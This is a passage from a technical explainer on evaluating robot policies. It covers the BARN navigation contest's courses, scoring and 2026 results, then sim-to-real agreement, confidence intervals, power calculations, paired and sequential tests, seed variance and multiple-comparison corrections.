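- *Dispersion*, how often the view switches between open and blocked as the robot looks all the way round. More switches mean more possible ways to go.
- *Characteristic dimension*, the width of the free space along its narrowest axis.
- *Tortuosity*, the length of the path divided by the straight-line distance. It averages 1.21 and reaches 1.71.

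Several measures are necessary because each misses something. In a long tunnel whose walls almost touch the robot's sides, for example, average visibility may be high because the robot can see far ahead and behind, but the characteristic dimension is low.

To measure how hard the courses were in practice, Perille and colleagues ran each planner five times on every course, for a total of 3,000 simulated runs. They defined difficulty as the average travel time per metre of path, with a 30-second penalty for a run that didn't reach the goal. One failure in ten runs adds as much difficulty as a 3-second delay in every run. They then trained a small neural network to predict difficulty from the five measures.

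The physical check used 50 runs on five new courses built out of cardboard boxes. Measured travel time rose almost one for one with predicted difficulty (the fitted line had a slope of 0.96). This is encouraging, but five courses are few, and the difficulty measure reflects what was hard for these two planners, so a course where both get stuck may be easy for a system that works differently.

### Why some courses stay hidden

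Anyone can download the 300 courses, and contest teams develop their software on them. A team could therefore do well on these courses by adjusting its settings until the robot gets round each awkward corner. To prevent this, the organisers generate another 50 courses, keep them private, and run every entry ten times on each.

The hidden courses come from the same kind of generator that the teams have. A good score is evidence that a system can handle new courses of a familiar kind, but not that it can handle stairs, glass doors or people. Hidden courses can also become less informative with repeated use. If a team could submit twenty versions and keep the best-scoring one, its score would partly reflect luck on those 50 courses.

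### One course in numbers

For each run on course $i$, the score since 2024 has been

$$s_i=\mathbf{1}_i^{\text{success}}\times\frac{\mathrm{OT}_i}{\mathrm{clip}(\mathrm{AT}_i,\ 2\,\mathrm{OT}_i,\ 8\,\mathrm{OT}_i)}$$

The first factor is 1 if the robot reaches the goal without a collision and 0 otherwise. $\mathrm{AT}$ is the actual travel time, and $\mathrm{OT}$ is the time the robot would need for the shortest path at its top speed of 2 m/s. The clip function raises times below $2\,\mathrm{OT}$ to $2\,\mathrm{OT}$ and lowers times above $8\,\mathrm{OT}$ to $8\,\mathrm{OT}$.

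If the shortest path is 6 m long, $\mathrm{OT}$ is 3 seconds, so the limits are 6 and 24 seconds:

| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in 5 s | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| Reaches the goal in 12 s | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| Reaches the goal in 40 s | 3/24 = 0.125 |
| Collides or never arrives | 0 |

As with SPL, a middling score can hide crashes. A robot that always arrives safely after 40 seconds averages 0.125 on this course, and so does one that finishes in 5 seconds on one run in four and crashes on the other three.

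An average score near the top of the scale is more informative about the success rate. A successful run earns at most 0.5, so the success rate must be at least the average score divided by 0.5.

### Recounting the 2026 contest

*Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, by Xiao, Xu and colleagues, reports on the contest held in Vienna in June 2026. IN2BOT, a team from the Beijing Institute of Technology, got the best simulated score, 0.4975. Dividing that score by 0.5 gives a success rate of at least 99.5%, so IN2BOT's robot failed at most 2 of its 500 simulated runs.

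Four teams then competed on three physical courses made of cardboard boxes, with only a few centimetres of room around the robot. On each course, a team began with a "cold" run, without adjusting its software to the course. It then had five timed runs and could make adjustments along the way. The best three timed runs on each course counted, for a total of nine per team. The organisers credited IN2BOT with 7 successes out of 9 and EW-Glab, from Ewha Womans University, with 5.

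Xiao and colleagues also list the result of every run. The counts below are calculated from their table and include the cold runs, so each team has six runs per course:

| Team | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | All runs | Timed runs only | Credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN2BOT | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 of 18 | 7 of 15 | 7 of 9 |
| EW-Glab | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 of 18 | 6 of 15 | 5 of 9 |
| Team Robo | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 18 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 9 |
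| UFAM + INDT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 9 |

If all runs counted equally, the top two teams would tie, and EW-Glab would win because the contest breaks ties by travel time and it was much faster. But the actual rule counts at most three successes per course, and EW-Glab had five on the second course. One of those five was the only successful cold run in the contest. The rules give a bonus for it, but EW-Glab's score of 5 out of 9 doesn't seem to include one. With the bonus, EW-Glab would have scored 6 and still come second.

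On the third course, wireless interference kept EW-Glab from connecting to its robot for most of the session, while a semi-final of another robot race was taking place nearby. Some of the team's six failures there may have had nothing to do with navigation. On the first two courses, EW-Glab succeeded in 7 of 12 runs and IN2BOT in 4 of 12.

Counting the best three of five runs makes robots look more reliable than they are. A robot with a 60% chance of success in each run would score 86% on average. IN2BOT scored 7 out of 9, or 78%, although it completed only 47% of its timed runs.

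The raw count can be misleading in the other direction, because failures carry no penalty once a team has three successes. In the 2022 contest, the team from the University of Texas at Austin first completed three careful runs on a course and then attempted faster ones, most of which failed.

IN2BOT's success rate was 99.5% in simulation and 39% on the physical courses, but these figures don't isolate the effect of moving from simulation to reality. The physical courses were deliberately hard, whereas the simulated ones range from nearly open to very tight, and the team could adjust its software between runs. The cold runs come closest to testing unadjusted software, and one of the 12 succeeded, but they also took place on the harder courses.

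### The earlier contests

The organisers' reports on the earlier contests have the same main title. The last column is again a count from the published tables, including cold runs where they took place:

| Year | Best simulated score | Physical winner | Winner's rank among teams in simulation | Credited | All listed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.2415 of 0.25 | UT Austin | 2nd | 8 of 9 | not listed |
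| 2023 | 0.2490 of 0.25 | KUL+FM | 1st | 9 of 9 | 12 of 15 |
| 2024 | 0.4762 of 0.5 | LiCS-KI | 1st | 6 of 9 | 10 of 15 |
| 2025 | 0.4878 of 0.5 | RRSL | 7th | 7 of 9 | 9 of 17 |
| 2026 | 0.4975 of 0.5 | IN2BOT | 1st | 7 of 9 | 7 of 18 |

The 2022 contest looks like a clear case of simulated scores failing to hold on physical courses. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2022) report that Temple University had the best simulated score but came last of three teams on the physical courses, with 2 successes in 9 trials. Temple's team blamed this partly on having trained its policy on a smaller robot, since most of the collisions were light grazes along the side. It also blamed the difference in courses, because the physical ones were all tight while many of the simulated ones were open.

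The scoring formula may also be partly responsible. In the first two contests, the lower time limit was $4\,\mathrm{OT}$ instead of $2\,\mathrm{OT}$, so a robot earned nothing extra for averaging more than 0.5 m/s. The contest's website, *ICRA 2026 BARN Challenge*, now lists the old entries on the new scale. On that scale, UT Austin, which won on the physical courses, also has the highest simulated score of the 2022 entries, with 0.4594 to Temple's 0.4039.

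In 2023, Temple's team couldn't travel, so the organisers ran its simulation entry on the physical courses without adjusting it. The entry completed no runs (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The next year, the team that came third in simulation completed no physical runs, while the team that came fourth in simulation finished second on the physical courses (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2024).

The 2025 result needs two qualifications. First, only four of the eight invited teams attended, and the team that won in simulation wasn't one of them. Second, according to Xiao and colleagues' report on the contest, a collision counted only if it moved a box. RRSL's robot touched boxes in two of its five successful runs on the first course.

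That year's second course also had several routes through it. Some robots took a route from which their sensors missed a dead end, and later got stuck trying to go back to that dead end. The organisers decided to build future courses with only one route. Such courses are fairer, but they can't test how well a robot chooses between routes.

The leaderboard also shows a score for moving obstacles, which doesn't affect the ranking. It comes from *DynaBARN*, a set of 60 simulated environments in which obstacles follow different patterns of movement. In 2026, all but one of the teams with a main score have 0.0000 because teams could opt out and the organisers entered a zero for those that did. The zeros from 2025 came from tests in which robots failed to avoid the obstacles. Both kinds of zero now appear in the same list, although "not tested" would be a better entry for teams that opted out.

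### Measuring agreement between simulation and reality

To isolate the effect of the simulator, researchers need to run the same policy on the same layout in simulation and on a physical course. Kadian, Truong and colleagues did this in 2019 in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They arranged obstacles in a laboratory in several ways and scanned each arrangement in 3D. They then ran nine learned models on a real robot in the room and on a simulated robot in the scanned copies, using the same code.

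They measured agreement with the correlation between a model's simulated and real results. A value of 1 means that the nine points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. With the simulator settings from a 2019 navigation contest, the correlation for success was close to zero, largely because the models had learned to exploit sliding along walls. Kadian and colleagues then searched for settings that raised it:

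| | Contest settings | Adjusted settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of models in the wrong order by SPL | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

Even after the adjustment, simulated scores ranked the worse model higher in about one pair out of seven. The error rate may be higher for new models, since Kadian and colleagues chose the settings using these nine models and one laboratory.

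Matching the simulation to the real setup seems to matter in other tasks as well. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared real results, mostly for robot arms, with two kinds of simulation. The correlation was −0.475 for a standard set of simulated tasks and 0.895 for simulations that copied the real setup.

Simulated success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with real ones. If four policies succeed in 96%, 97%, 98% and 99% of simulated runs and in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of real ones, the correlation is a perfect 1. A buyer could use this simulator to choose the best policy but would badly overestimate how often that policy succeeds.

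Correlation can also be low for harmless reasons. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when all the policies have similar real success rates, and recommends adding measures based on rank. One of them is the mean maximum rank violation, which *SimFoundry* (2026) also uses. For each policy, find all the others that simulation puts on the wrong side of it, and take the largest gap in real success among them. Then average over the $K$ policies:

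$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ \max_{j}\ |x_i-x_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[\text{simulation reverses the order of } i \text{ and } j\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$. Swapping two policies with real success rates of 88% and 90% hardly matters, so this measure penalizes it only slightly.

The 2026 BARN results are an example, counting credited runs as real successes. UFAM + INDT ranked ahead of Team Robo in simulation, but on the physical courses UFAM + INDT succeeded in 0 of 9 runs and Team Robo in 3 of 9. No other pair of teams changed order, so the violation is 33 percentage points for each of these two teams and zero for the other two. The average is 17 points. The same calculation for 2025 gives 44 points, mainly because RRSL did much better on the physical courses than its simulated score suggested. Neither average is a good measure of the simulator, because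 each year had only four teams and the software changed between the simulated and physical phases.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few physical ones

Even a simulator that is often wrong can help estimate a real success rate, provided that someone measures its errors. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference:

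1. Draw a large number of layouts at random from the distribution of interest.
2. Run the policy in a simulated copy of every layout.
3. Choose a few of the layouts at random, build them, and run the policy there too.
4. On those few, average the real result minus the simulated one. This is the correction.
5. Add the correction to the average of all the simulated results.

With $n$ layouts tested in both worlds, $N$ more in simulation only, and $Y_i$ and $f_i$ for the real and simulated results on layout $i$, the estimate is

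$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)+\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i$$

The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the first term cancels the simulator's bias. A better simulator makes the estimate more precise.

Here is how that works for a fictional robot that completes 12 of 20 physical courses. The evaluator has a choice of two simulators and runs 500 courses in each, including copies of the 20 physical ones. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance:

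| | Physical runs only | With simulator A | With simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated success, all 500 courses | – | 70% | 99% |
| Simulated success, the 20 built courses | – | 13 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Courses where simulation and reality differ | – | 1 | 8 |
| Correction | – | −5 points | −40 points |
| Estimated real success | 60% | 65% | 59% |
| Standard error | 11 points | about 5 points | about 11 points |

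Simulator A nearly always predicts which courses the robot will fail. The real and simulated results rarely differ, so the correction is precise, and the other 480 simulated courses add useful information. Simulator B predicts success almost everywhere, so its errors vary as much as the real results do, and running it 500 times gains nothing. If a robot fails at most 2 of 500 simulated runs, like IN2BOT's, its evaluators are in the same position as with Simulator B unless the robot is almost as reliable in reality.

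One disagreement in 20 runs is weak evidence that simulator A is good. Badithela and colleagues therefore calculate confidence intervals that are valid for small samples, assuming only that each result lies between fixed limits, such as 0 and 1. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses a version of this method that calculates separate intervals for the correction and the simulated average, then adds them. It assigns about 90% of the permitted error rate to the correction, which is estimated from far fewer runs.

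In tests with robot arms, Badithela and colleagues needed 20% to 25% fewer physical trials to get similarly tight intervals, which would mean 30 to 32 trials instead of 40. They also report a case where the simulator was too inaccurate to help. They didn't test the method on navigation.

The method's guarantee holds only if the evaluator draws all the layouts independently from the distribution that the claim is about and picks at random which ones to build. If the evaluator builds only the easiest courses, and the simulator's errors grow with difficulty, the correction will be too small. The policy must also stay the same throughout.

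The BARN finals don't meet these conditions, because the organisers design three especially hard courses and let teams adjust their software. The organisers could meet them by drawing some of the hidden courses at random, building those from boxes, and running each team's simulation entry unchanged. Perille and colleagues have already shown that generated courses can be built from boxes.

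## How many runs a comparison of two policies needs

Suppose the BARN organisers build 20 of their hidden courses and a robot collides on two of them. The observed collision rate is 10%, but another 20 courses from the same generator could easily have produced no collisions, or four. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments.

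### An interval for a collision rate

The textbook interval is the observed rate $\hat p$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. For 2 collisions in 20 runs this gives −3% to 23%, even though a collision rate can't be negative. The formula can fail because it estimates the standard error from the observed rate, which may be far from the true rate.

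The Wilson interval instead keeps every rate $p$ that is compatible with the data, using the standard error that $p$ itself would imply. With $z=1.96$, it contains all $p$ for which $|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Squaring both sides and solving for $p$ gives the two ends:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end $p_L$ is the rate at which a robot would have only a 2.5% chance of colliding at least $k$ times in $n$ runs. Its upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of colliding at most $k$ times:

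$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

| Collisions | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 20 | 2.8% to 30.1% | 1.2% to 31.7% |
| 20 in 200 | 6.6% to 14.9% | 6.2% to 15.0% |

The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, so it is the better choice for a safety claim. The Wilson interval is narrower, but its coverage falls below 95% for some rates. With 200 runs, the choice between them makes little difference.

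The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs make it only about three times narrower. *RoboLab* (2026) notes that near a success rate of 50%, the margin is about 30 percentage points with 10 runs and 10 points with 100.

### Telling 60% from 70%

Comparing two policies takes more runs than measuring one, because both rates are uncertain. Checking whether their intervals overlap is a poor test. If one policy succeeds in 150 of 250 runs and another in 175 of 250, the Wilson intervals overlap between 64% and 66%. But a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.02. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the policies were equally good.)

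To plan a comparison, the evaluator has to choose a significance level and a power. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, usually 80%.

Suppose the true success rates are 60% and 70%, and each policy gets $n$ independent runs. If both policies had the average rate, 65%, the observed gap would have a standard error of $\sqrt{2\times 0.65\times 0.35/n}=\sqrt{0.455/n}$. The test declares a difference when the gap exceeds 1.96 of these. With the real rates, the standard error is $\sqrt{(0.6\times 0.4+0.7\times 0.3)/n}=\sqrt{0.45/n}$. For 80% power, the true gap of 0.10 has to lie 0.84 of these above the threshold:

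$$0.10=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.455}{n}}+0.84\sqrt{\frac{0.45}{n}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\approx 356$$

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, give the same figure. The same calculation for other gaps gives:

| Rates to tell apart | Runs per policy |
|---|---|
| 60% and 80% success | 82 |
| 60% and 70% success | 356 |
| 60% and 65% success | 1,471 |
| 10% and 5% collisions | 435 |

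A new policy that cuts the collision rate from 10% to 5% would be a big improvement, but an evaluator would need 870 runs in total, across the old and new policies, to have a good chance of confirming it. Halving the difference between the two collision rates would roughly quadruple the number of runs needed.

Few physical tests use nearly that many runs. With 20 runs per policy, a test would detect the difference between 60% and 70% only about one time in ten. The result would be significant only if the observed gap were at least 30 points, which is at least three times the real gap. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites an example in which one policy leads by 18 points after 20 runs each but still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being worse.

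Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, had the same problem with a robot arm that puts a toy carrot on a plate. One policy succeeded in 68% of 100 runs when distracting objects were rarer and 59% when they were more common. They could not determine with any of their tests whether the distractions had made a difference. They estimate that an answer would take about 500 runs per condition, and the formula above gives 448. They also point out that an inconclusive test is not evidence that the two rates are equal.

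### Running both policies on the same layouts

The evaluator can often save runs by testing both policies on the same layouts. Suppose policies A and B each drive once through the same 100 layouts:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 58 | 2 |
| A fails | 12 | 28 |

A succeeds on 60 layouts and B on 70. On 86 layouts they have the same outcome, which gives no information about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the 14 others, called discordant pairs. If the policies were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss. The p-value is twice the probability of two or fewer heads in 14 tosses:

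$$p=\frac{2}{2^{14}}\left[\binom{14}{0}+\binom{14}{1}+\binom{14}{2}\right]=\frac{2\times 106}{16{,}384}\approx 0.013$$

Fisher's exact test, which ignores the pairing, gives about 0.18 for the same 60 and 70 successes.

Pairing helps here because the two policies mostly fail on the same layouts. If A alone had succeeded on 18 layouts and B alone on 28, the totals would still be 60 and 70, but McNemar's test would give about 0.18 too. In general, if $\psi$ is the share of layouts with discordant outcomes and $\delta$ is the gap in success rates, the number of layouts for 80% power is

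$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

If two policies have success rates of 60% and 70%, the evaluator needs 108 layouts when their outcomes differ on 14% of layouts. If their outcomes are unrelated, they differ on 46% of layouts, and the evaluator needs 359. Pairing can increase the number of layouts needed if each policy tends to succeed where the other fails. When outcomes differ on 70% of layouts, for example, the evaluator needs 548.

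Papers should therefore report the number of discordant pairs along with the p-value, as *NeutronGym* (2026) does for language-model agents. Otherwise readers can't see how few episodes the difference depends on.

The evaluator can make outcomes more alike by also using the same random numbers for both robots, so that they start at the same angle and their wheels slip at the same moments. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) does this as far as physical robots allow, matching the starting conditions and using the same random numbers inside both policies. The match weakens once the robots act differently. A slip at the tenth second may send one robot into the table while the other, which took the detour, slips on open floor.

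Pairing works for comparing conditions as well as policies. For example, Pham and colleagues ran each agent on the same 1,839 episodes with sliding and with blocking.

### Episodes, layouts and training seeds

All these calculations count independent runs, and which runs are independent depends on the claim. For someone buying one trained robot, the relevant variation is between episodes. A researcher who claims that an algorithm produces safe robots also needs to account for variation between training seeds.

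Suppose an algorithm's policies collide in 10% of episodes on average, but the rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With $S$ seeds and $E$ episodes for each, all on new layouts, the standard error of the algorithm's estimated collision rate is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{S\,E}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is 8 points and $\sigma_{\text{episode}}$, the spread of single outcomes around each policy's own rate, is about 29 points.

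| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 points |

Running one policy for 1,000 episodes estimates its collision rate to within about 2 percentage points. But training with another seed could easily produce a policy whose rate is 8 points higher, and running the first policy for more episodes can't detect that. Spreading the same 1,000 episodes over policies trained with ten seeds cuts the error in the training method's average collision rate by two thirds. With those ten seeds, running ten times as many episodes barely reduces the error further.

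Layouts raise the same problem. If runs on the same course tend to have the same outcome, a BARN entry's 500 runs on 50 hidden courses carry less information than runs on 500 separate courses would. With $m$ runs per course and a correlation $\rho$ between outcomes on the same course, the effective number of runs is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho=0.5$, the 500 runs give as much information as about 91 independent runs. If every run on a given course had the same result, they would give only as much as 50. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* argues that the sample size for a claim about unfamiliar objects should be the number of objects, not the number of attempts.

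When robots operate continuously, dependence between jobs can be easy to miss. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) tests factory robots that do one job after another without a reset, so a dropped part can spoil several later jobs. The sample size is then the number of whole runs, not the number of jobs.

A bootstrap turns these levels into an interval by resampling the data many times. If every policy drove the same layouts, it works like this:

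1. Draw as many seeds as there are in the study, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw the layouts in the same way.
3. Average the outcomes of every drawn policy on every drawn layout.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

If each policy had its own layouts, the second step of the bootstrap draws layouts separately within each chosen seed. Drawing single episodes from one pool would be wrong, because it treats 1,000 episodes of one policy as if they came from 1,000 policies. To compare two algorithms on shared layouts, the evaluator uses the same drawn layouts for both and records the difference each time. The bootstrap is limited when there are only three seeds, because it can do little more than resample the same three numbers.

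### Ten seeds with 1,000 episodes each

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, used a design that separates these levels. They trained every method with ten seeds and tested each resulting policy for 1,000 episodes. In one task, a simulated vehicle follows a weaving line that deliberately leaves its lane, and an episode is safe if the vehicle stays in the lane and within a limit on its heading. These are the shares of safe episodes for four methods, including their own, PS2-RL:

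| Method | All 10,000 episodes | Interquartile mean over seeds | 95% interval for that mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 16.7% | 0.0% to 66.7% |
| CPO | 64.2% | 73.7% | 32.5% to 99.6% |
| MPS | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.5% to 98.2% |
| PS2-RL | 100% | 100% | 100% to 100% |

The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the results. For SAC-Lagrangian, the interval based on seeds covers two thirds of the scale, whereas treating the 10,000 episodes as independent would give an interval of only 29.1% to 30.9%.

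The reason seems to be that each policy was either very good or useless. The figures for SAC-Lagrangian are exactly what we would get if three of the ten policies were safe in every episode and the other seven in none. (With ten results, the usual software drops the lowest two and the highest two, then averages the other six. One of those six would be 100% and the rest 0%, which gives 16.7%.) If so, the study has ten observations of whether this algorithm learns to be safe. In a table of Wilson intervals for ten trials, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives 11% to 60% for three successes.

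The MPS policies all behaved similarly, so the pooled figure was a good summary. Only separating the 10,000 episodes by seed could show this.

PS2-RL's interval has zero width because resampling ten identical results always gives the same result. The bootstrap can't account for failures that didn't occur in those ten runs, so bounds for identical results need a different calculation.

### The measures in rliable

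The interquartile mean became popular through rliable, a software library that came with *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). At the time, RL papers often compared algorithms by a single average from a handful of training runs. The library offers several alternatives, all with bootstrap intervals that resample the runs within each task:

- *Interquartile mean.* It covers the pooled runs from all tasks and seeds. One freakishly good run can't raise it much, and it uses more of the data than the median does.
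- *Optimality gap.* This is the average shortfall from a target score, where runs above the target count as having no shortfall.
- *Performance profile.* For every possible score, a curve gives the share of runs that exceeded it. If one algorithm's curve lies above another's everywhere, the first is better at every threshold.

The interquartile mean can mislead in safety work because it discards the worst quarter of the runs. In Yun and colleagues' second task, a simulated drone flies a vertical loop under a ceiling. One method was safe in 99.9% of all episodes, or about ten violations in 10,000, but its interquartile mean was 100%. A performance profile of the seeds' collision rates keeps the bad seeds visible, as does printing all ten values.

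Gao and colleagues still recommend these measures, along with Wilson or Clopper-Pearson intervals for rates near 0 or 1. They add that papers combining several tasks should state each task's weight. They suggest that testing at more sites may be more useful than adding seeds when most of the variation is between sites.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

A training run usually saves many versions of the policy, called checkpoints. If the researcher tests them all and reports the best score, that score overstates how well the policy performs, because it is partly due to luck.

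Suppose a training run saves 20 checkpoints, each with a true success rate of 70%. If each is tested on 20 episodes, the best score will average about 88%. With 200 episodes each, it will still average about 76%. A confidence interval around the best score doesn't correct this bias, because it is calculated as if the checkpoint had not been chosen for its high score. Reporting the best of ten seeds inflates the result in the same way.

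Choosing the checkpoint on one set of layouts and then testing only that checkpoint on fresh layouts avoids the bias. Always using the last checkpoint also avoids it, though the policy may be worse. Gao and colleagues give the published example of OpenVLA-OFT, a robot-control model whose scores are limited as an independent test because a checkpoint was selected every 50,000 training steps.

When comparing two algorithms, evaluators should choose from the same number of checkpoints for each. Otherwise the one with more checkpoints gains an advantage unrelated to the quality of its policies.

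### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

The calculation that gave 356 runs fixes the number in advance. If the new policy is far better, most of those runs are unnecessary. But an evaluator who applies an ordinary significance test after every few runs, and stops at the first significant result, will too often claim a difference that doesn't exist. With ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, two equally good policies will appear to differ about 19% of the time.

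Sequential tests allow for the repeated checks. Snyder and colleagues' test, STEP, does so for outcomes that are either success or failure. The evaluator first sets the acceptable error rate $\alpha^*$ (not the alpha of CVaR) and the largest affordable number of runs per policy, $N_{\max}$. The procedure is then:

1. Divide the permitted error over the test. Snyder and colleagues allow $\alpha^*/N_{\max}$ at each step, so with 5% and 500 runs, each step may add 0.01 percentage points.
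2. For every step $n$, list the possible pairs of success counts, such as 12 for the old policy and 19 for the new.
3. Find the largest set of pairs at which the test may stop and declare the new policy better, without using more than the error allowed so far. This has to hold whatever success rate two equally good policies share.
4. Run the two policies in turn. Stop when the counts enter that set or the matching set for the old policy, or when the runs are used up.

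A computer does the first three steps before the robot moves. In one physical test, two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 runs. STEP would have stopped after 19 runs of each. Raising the limit to 500 would have increased this only to 23, so a generous limit adds few runs.

In three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 runs per policy, while two earlier sequential tests needed 554 and 578. The claim that STEP saves up to 32% comes from the comparison with the 578-run test. STEP needed 36 runs to reach a decision on one task and 225 on another, in which the policies succeeded in 0% and 3% of runs.

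### Graded outcomes

Success or failure is a crude measure of a run. *Beyond Binary Success* introduces N-SCORE, a sequential test that works with any score between 0 and 1. For a navigating robot, the score could be the share of the route it completes before its first contact.

The test works like a bet on the new policy. The evaluator starts with a stake of $X_0=1$. After each pair of runs, with $r_1$ for the new policy's score and $r_0$ for the old one's, the stake becomes

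$$X_n=\big(1+\xi_n(r_1-r_0)\big)\,X_{n-1}$$

The bet size, $\xi_n$, lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier runs. When the stake reaches $1/\alpha^*$, which is 20 for an error rate of 5%, we conclude that the new policy is better.

If the new policy completes 90% of the route and the old one 50%, and $\xi_n$ is 0.5, the stake is multiplied by 1.2. Seventeen such pairs in a row would raise it above 20. If the scores were reversed, the stake would be multiplied by 0.8.

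If the new policy is no better, the bet isn't profitable on average. The expected stake therefore never exceeds 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches the threshold of 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however often the evaluator checks the results, and the evaluator doesn't need to set a maximum number of runs.

The authors replayed data from robot-arm tests that compared a pretrained policy with one trained from scratch. The numbers below are total runs for both policies over five tasks:

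| | Fixed batches | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Physical robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

N-SCORE thus saved 70% of the runs in simulation and 43% on physical robots. These savings would have been smaller if the original experimenters had planned smaller fixed batches than the 200 runs per policy and task they used in simulation and the 50 they used on physical robots. An older sequential test for graded scores needed 604 runs in simulation and only 260 on physical robots, so most of the gain comes from stopping early and using graded scores rather than from N-SCORE in particular.

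A graded score can also measure something other than collision-free success. Suppose one robot always scrapes something after 80% of the route, while another finishes 70% of its runs without contact and hits something immediately in the rest. If the score is the fraction of the route completed before contact, they average 0.8 and 0.7. Given enough runs, the test would favour the first robot, even though it never finishes a run without contact. An evaluator who cares about collision-free success should compare that directly, even though it takes more runs.

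### When the conditions drift

All of these tests assume that the runs are independent and that conditions stay the same. *The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics* (Bose and Kuang, 2021) shows how badly these assumptions can fail. At Google, two robots moved identical foam dice from one bin to another about 33,000 times over more than five months, using the same software and learned model throughout. Bose and Kuang compared the success rate in earlier periods with that of the last two weeks. Nobody had changed anything on purpose, so nearly all the 95% intervals for the difference should have included zero, but only one did.

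More runs would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong answer. Someone who had tested an old policy one month and a new one the next could have reported a highly significant improvement even if the two were identical. *Mulligan* (2026) cites a more extreme case, where a policy went from 13 successes in 20 runs to none in 8 runs from the same starting positions after an unrelated change in the lab. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.002 for that difference.

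Bose and Kuang recommend choosing at random which policy makes each run, so that worn parts and changes in lighting affect both alike. When they shuffled their own data into random groups, the differences between groups disappeared. This was inevitable, because each group then held a similar mix of weeks, but it illustrates why the method works. Random assignment also makes it harder for the operator to favour one policy. It protects only the comparison, because each policy's own success rate still depends on the state of the lab that month.

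Sequential tests also need protection against conditions that change between runs. If the evaluator runs the old policy in the morning, with the sun on the sensors, and the new one in the afternoon, when the sun has moved off them, the effect of the light can be mistaken for a difference between the policies. A sequential test doesn't correct this error and can lead to the wrong conclusion after fewer runs.

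### Many comparisons reported as one

A paper that compares two equally good policies on 20 separate tasks has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference at the 5% level. If it reports only that difference, readers will think the chance of a false positive was 5%, when it was 64%.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted error by the number of comparisons. Ranking ten policies involves 45 pairs, so the permitted error for each pair falls from 5% to 0.11%, and telling a 60% success rate from 70% then takes about 760 runs per policy instead of 356. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of runs by transferring the permitted error from settled comparisons to those still open, and by giving more runs to policies that are hard to separate. In the paper's tests, this method needed up to 50% fewer physical runs than other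 rigorous methods.

Whether a correction for multiple tests is necessary depends on the claim. Snyder and colleagues tested whether one policy was better than another on all three of their simulated tasks, allowed 1% error on each, and reported a total of 3%. The right total for that claim was 1%, because claiming it falsely requires the test to be wrong about a specific task where the policy isn't better. The allowances add up only when researchers would also report success on any single task.

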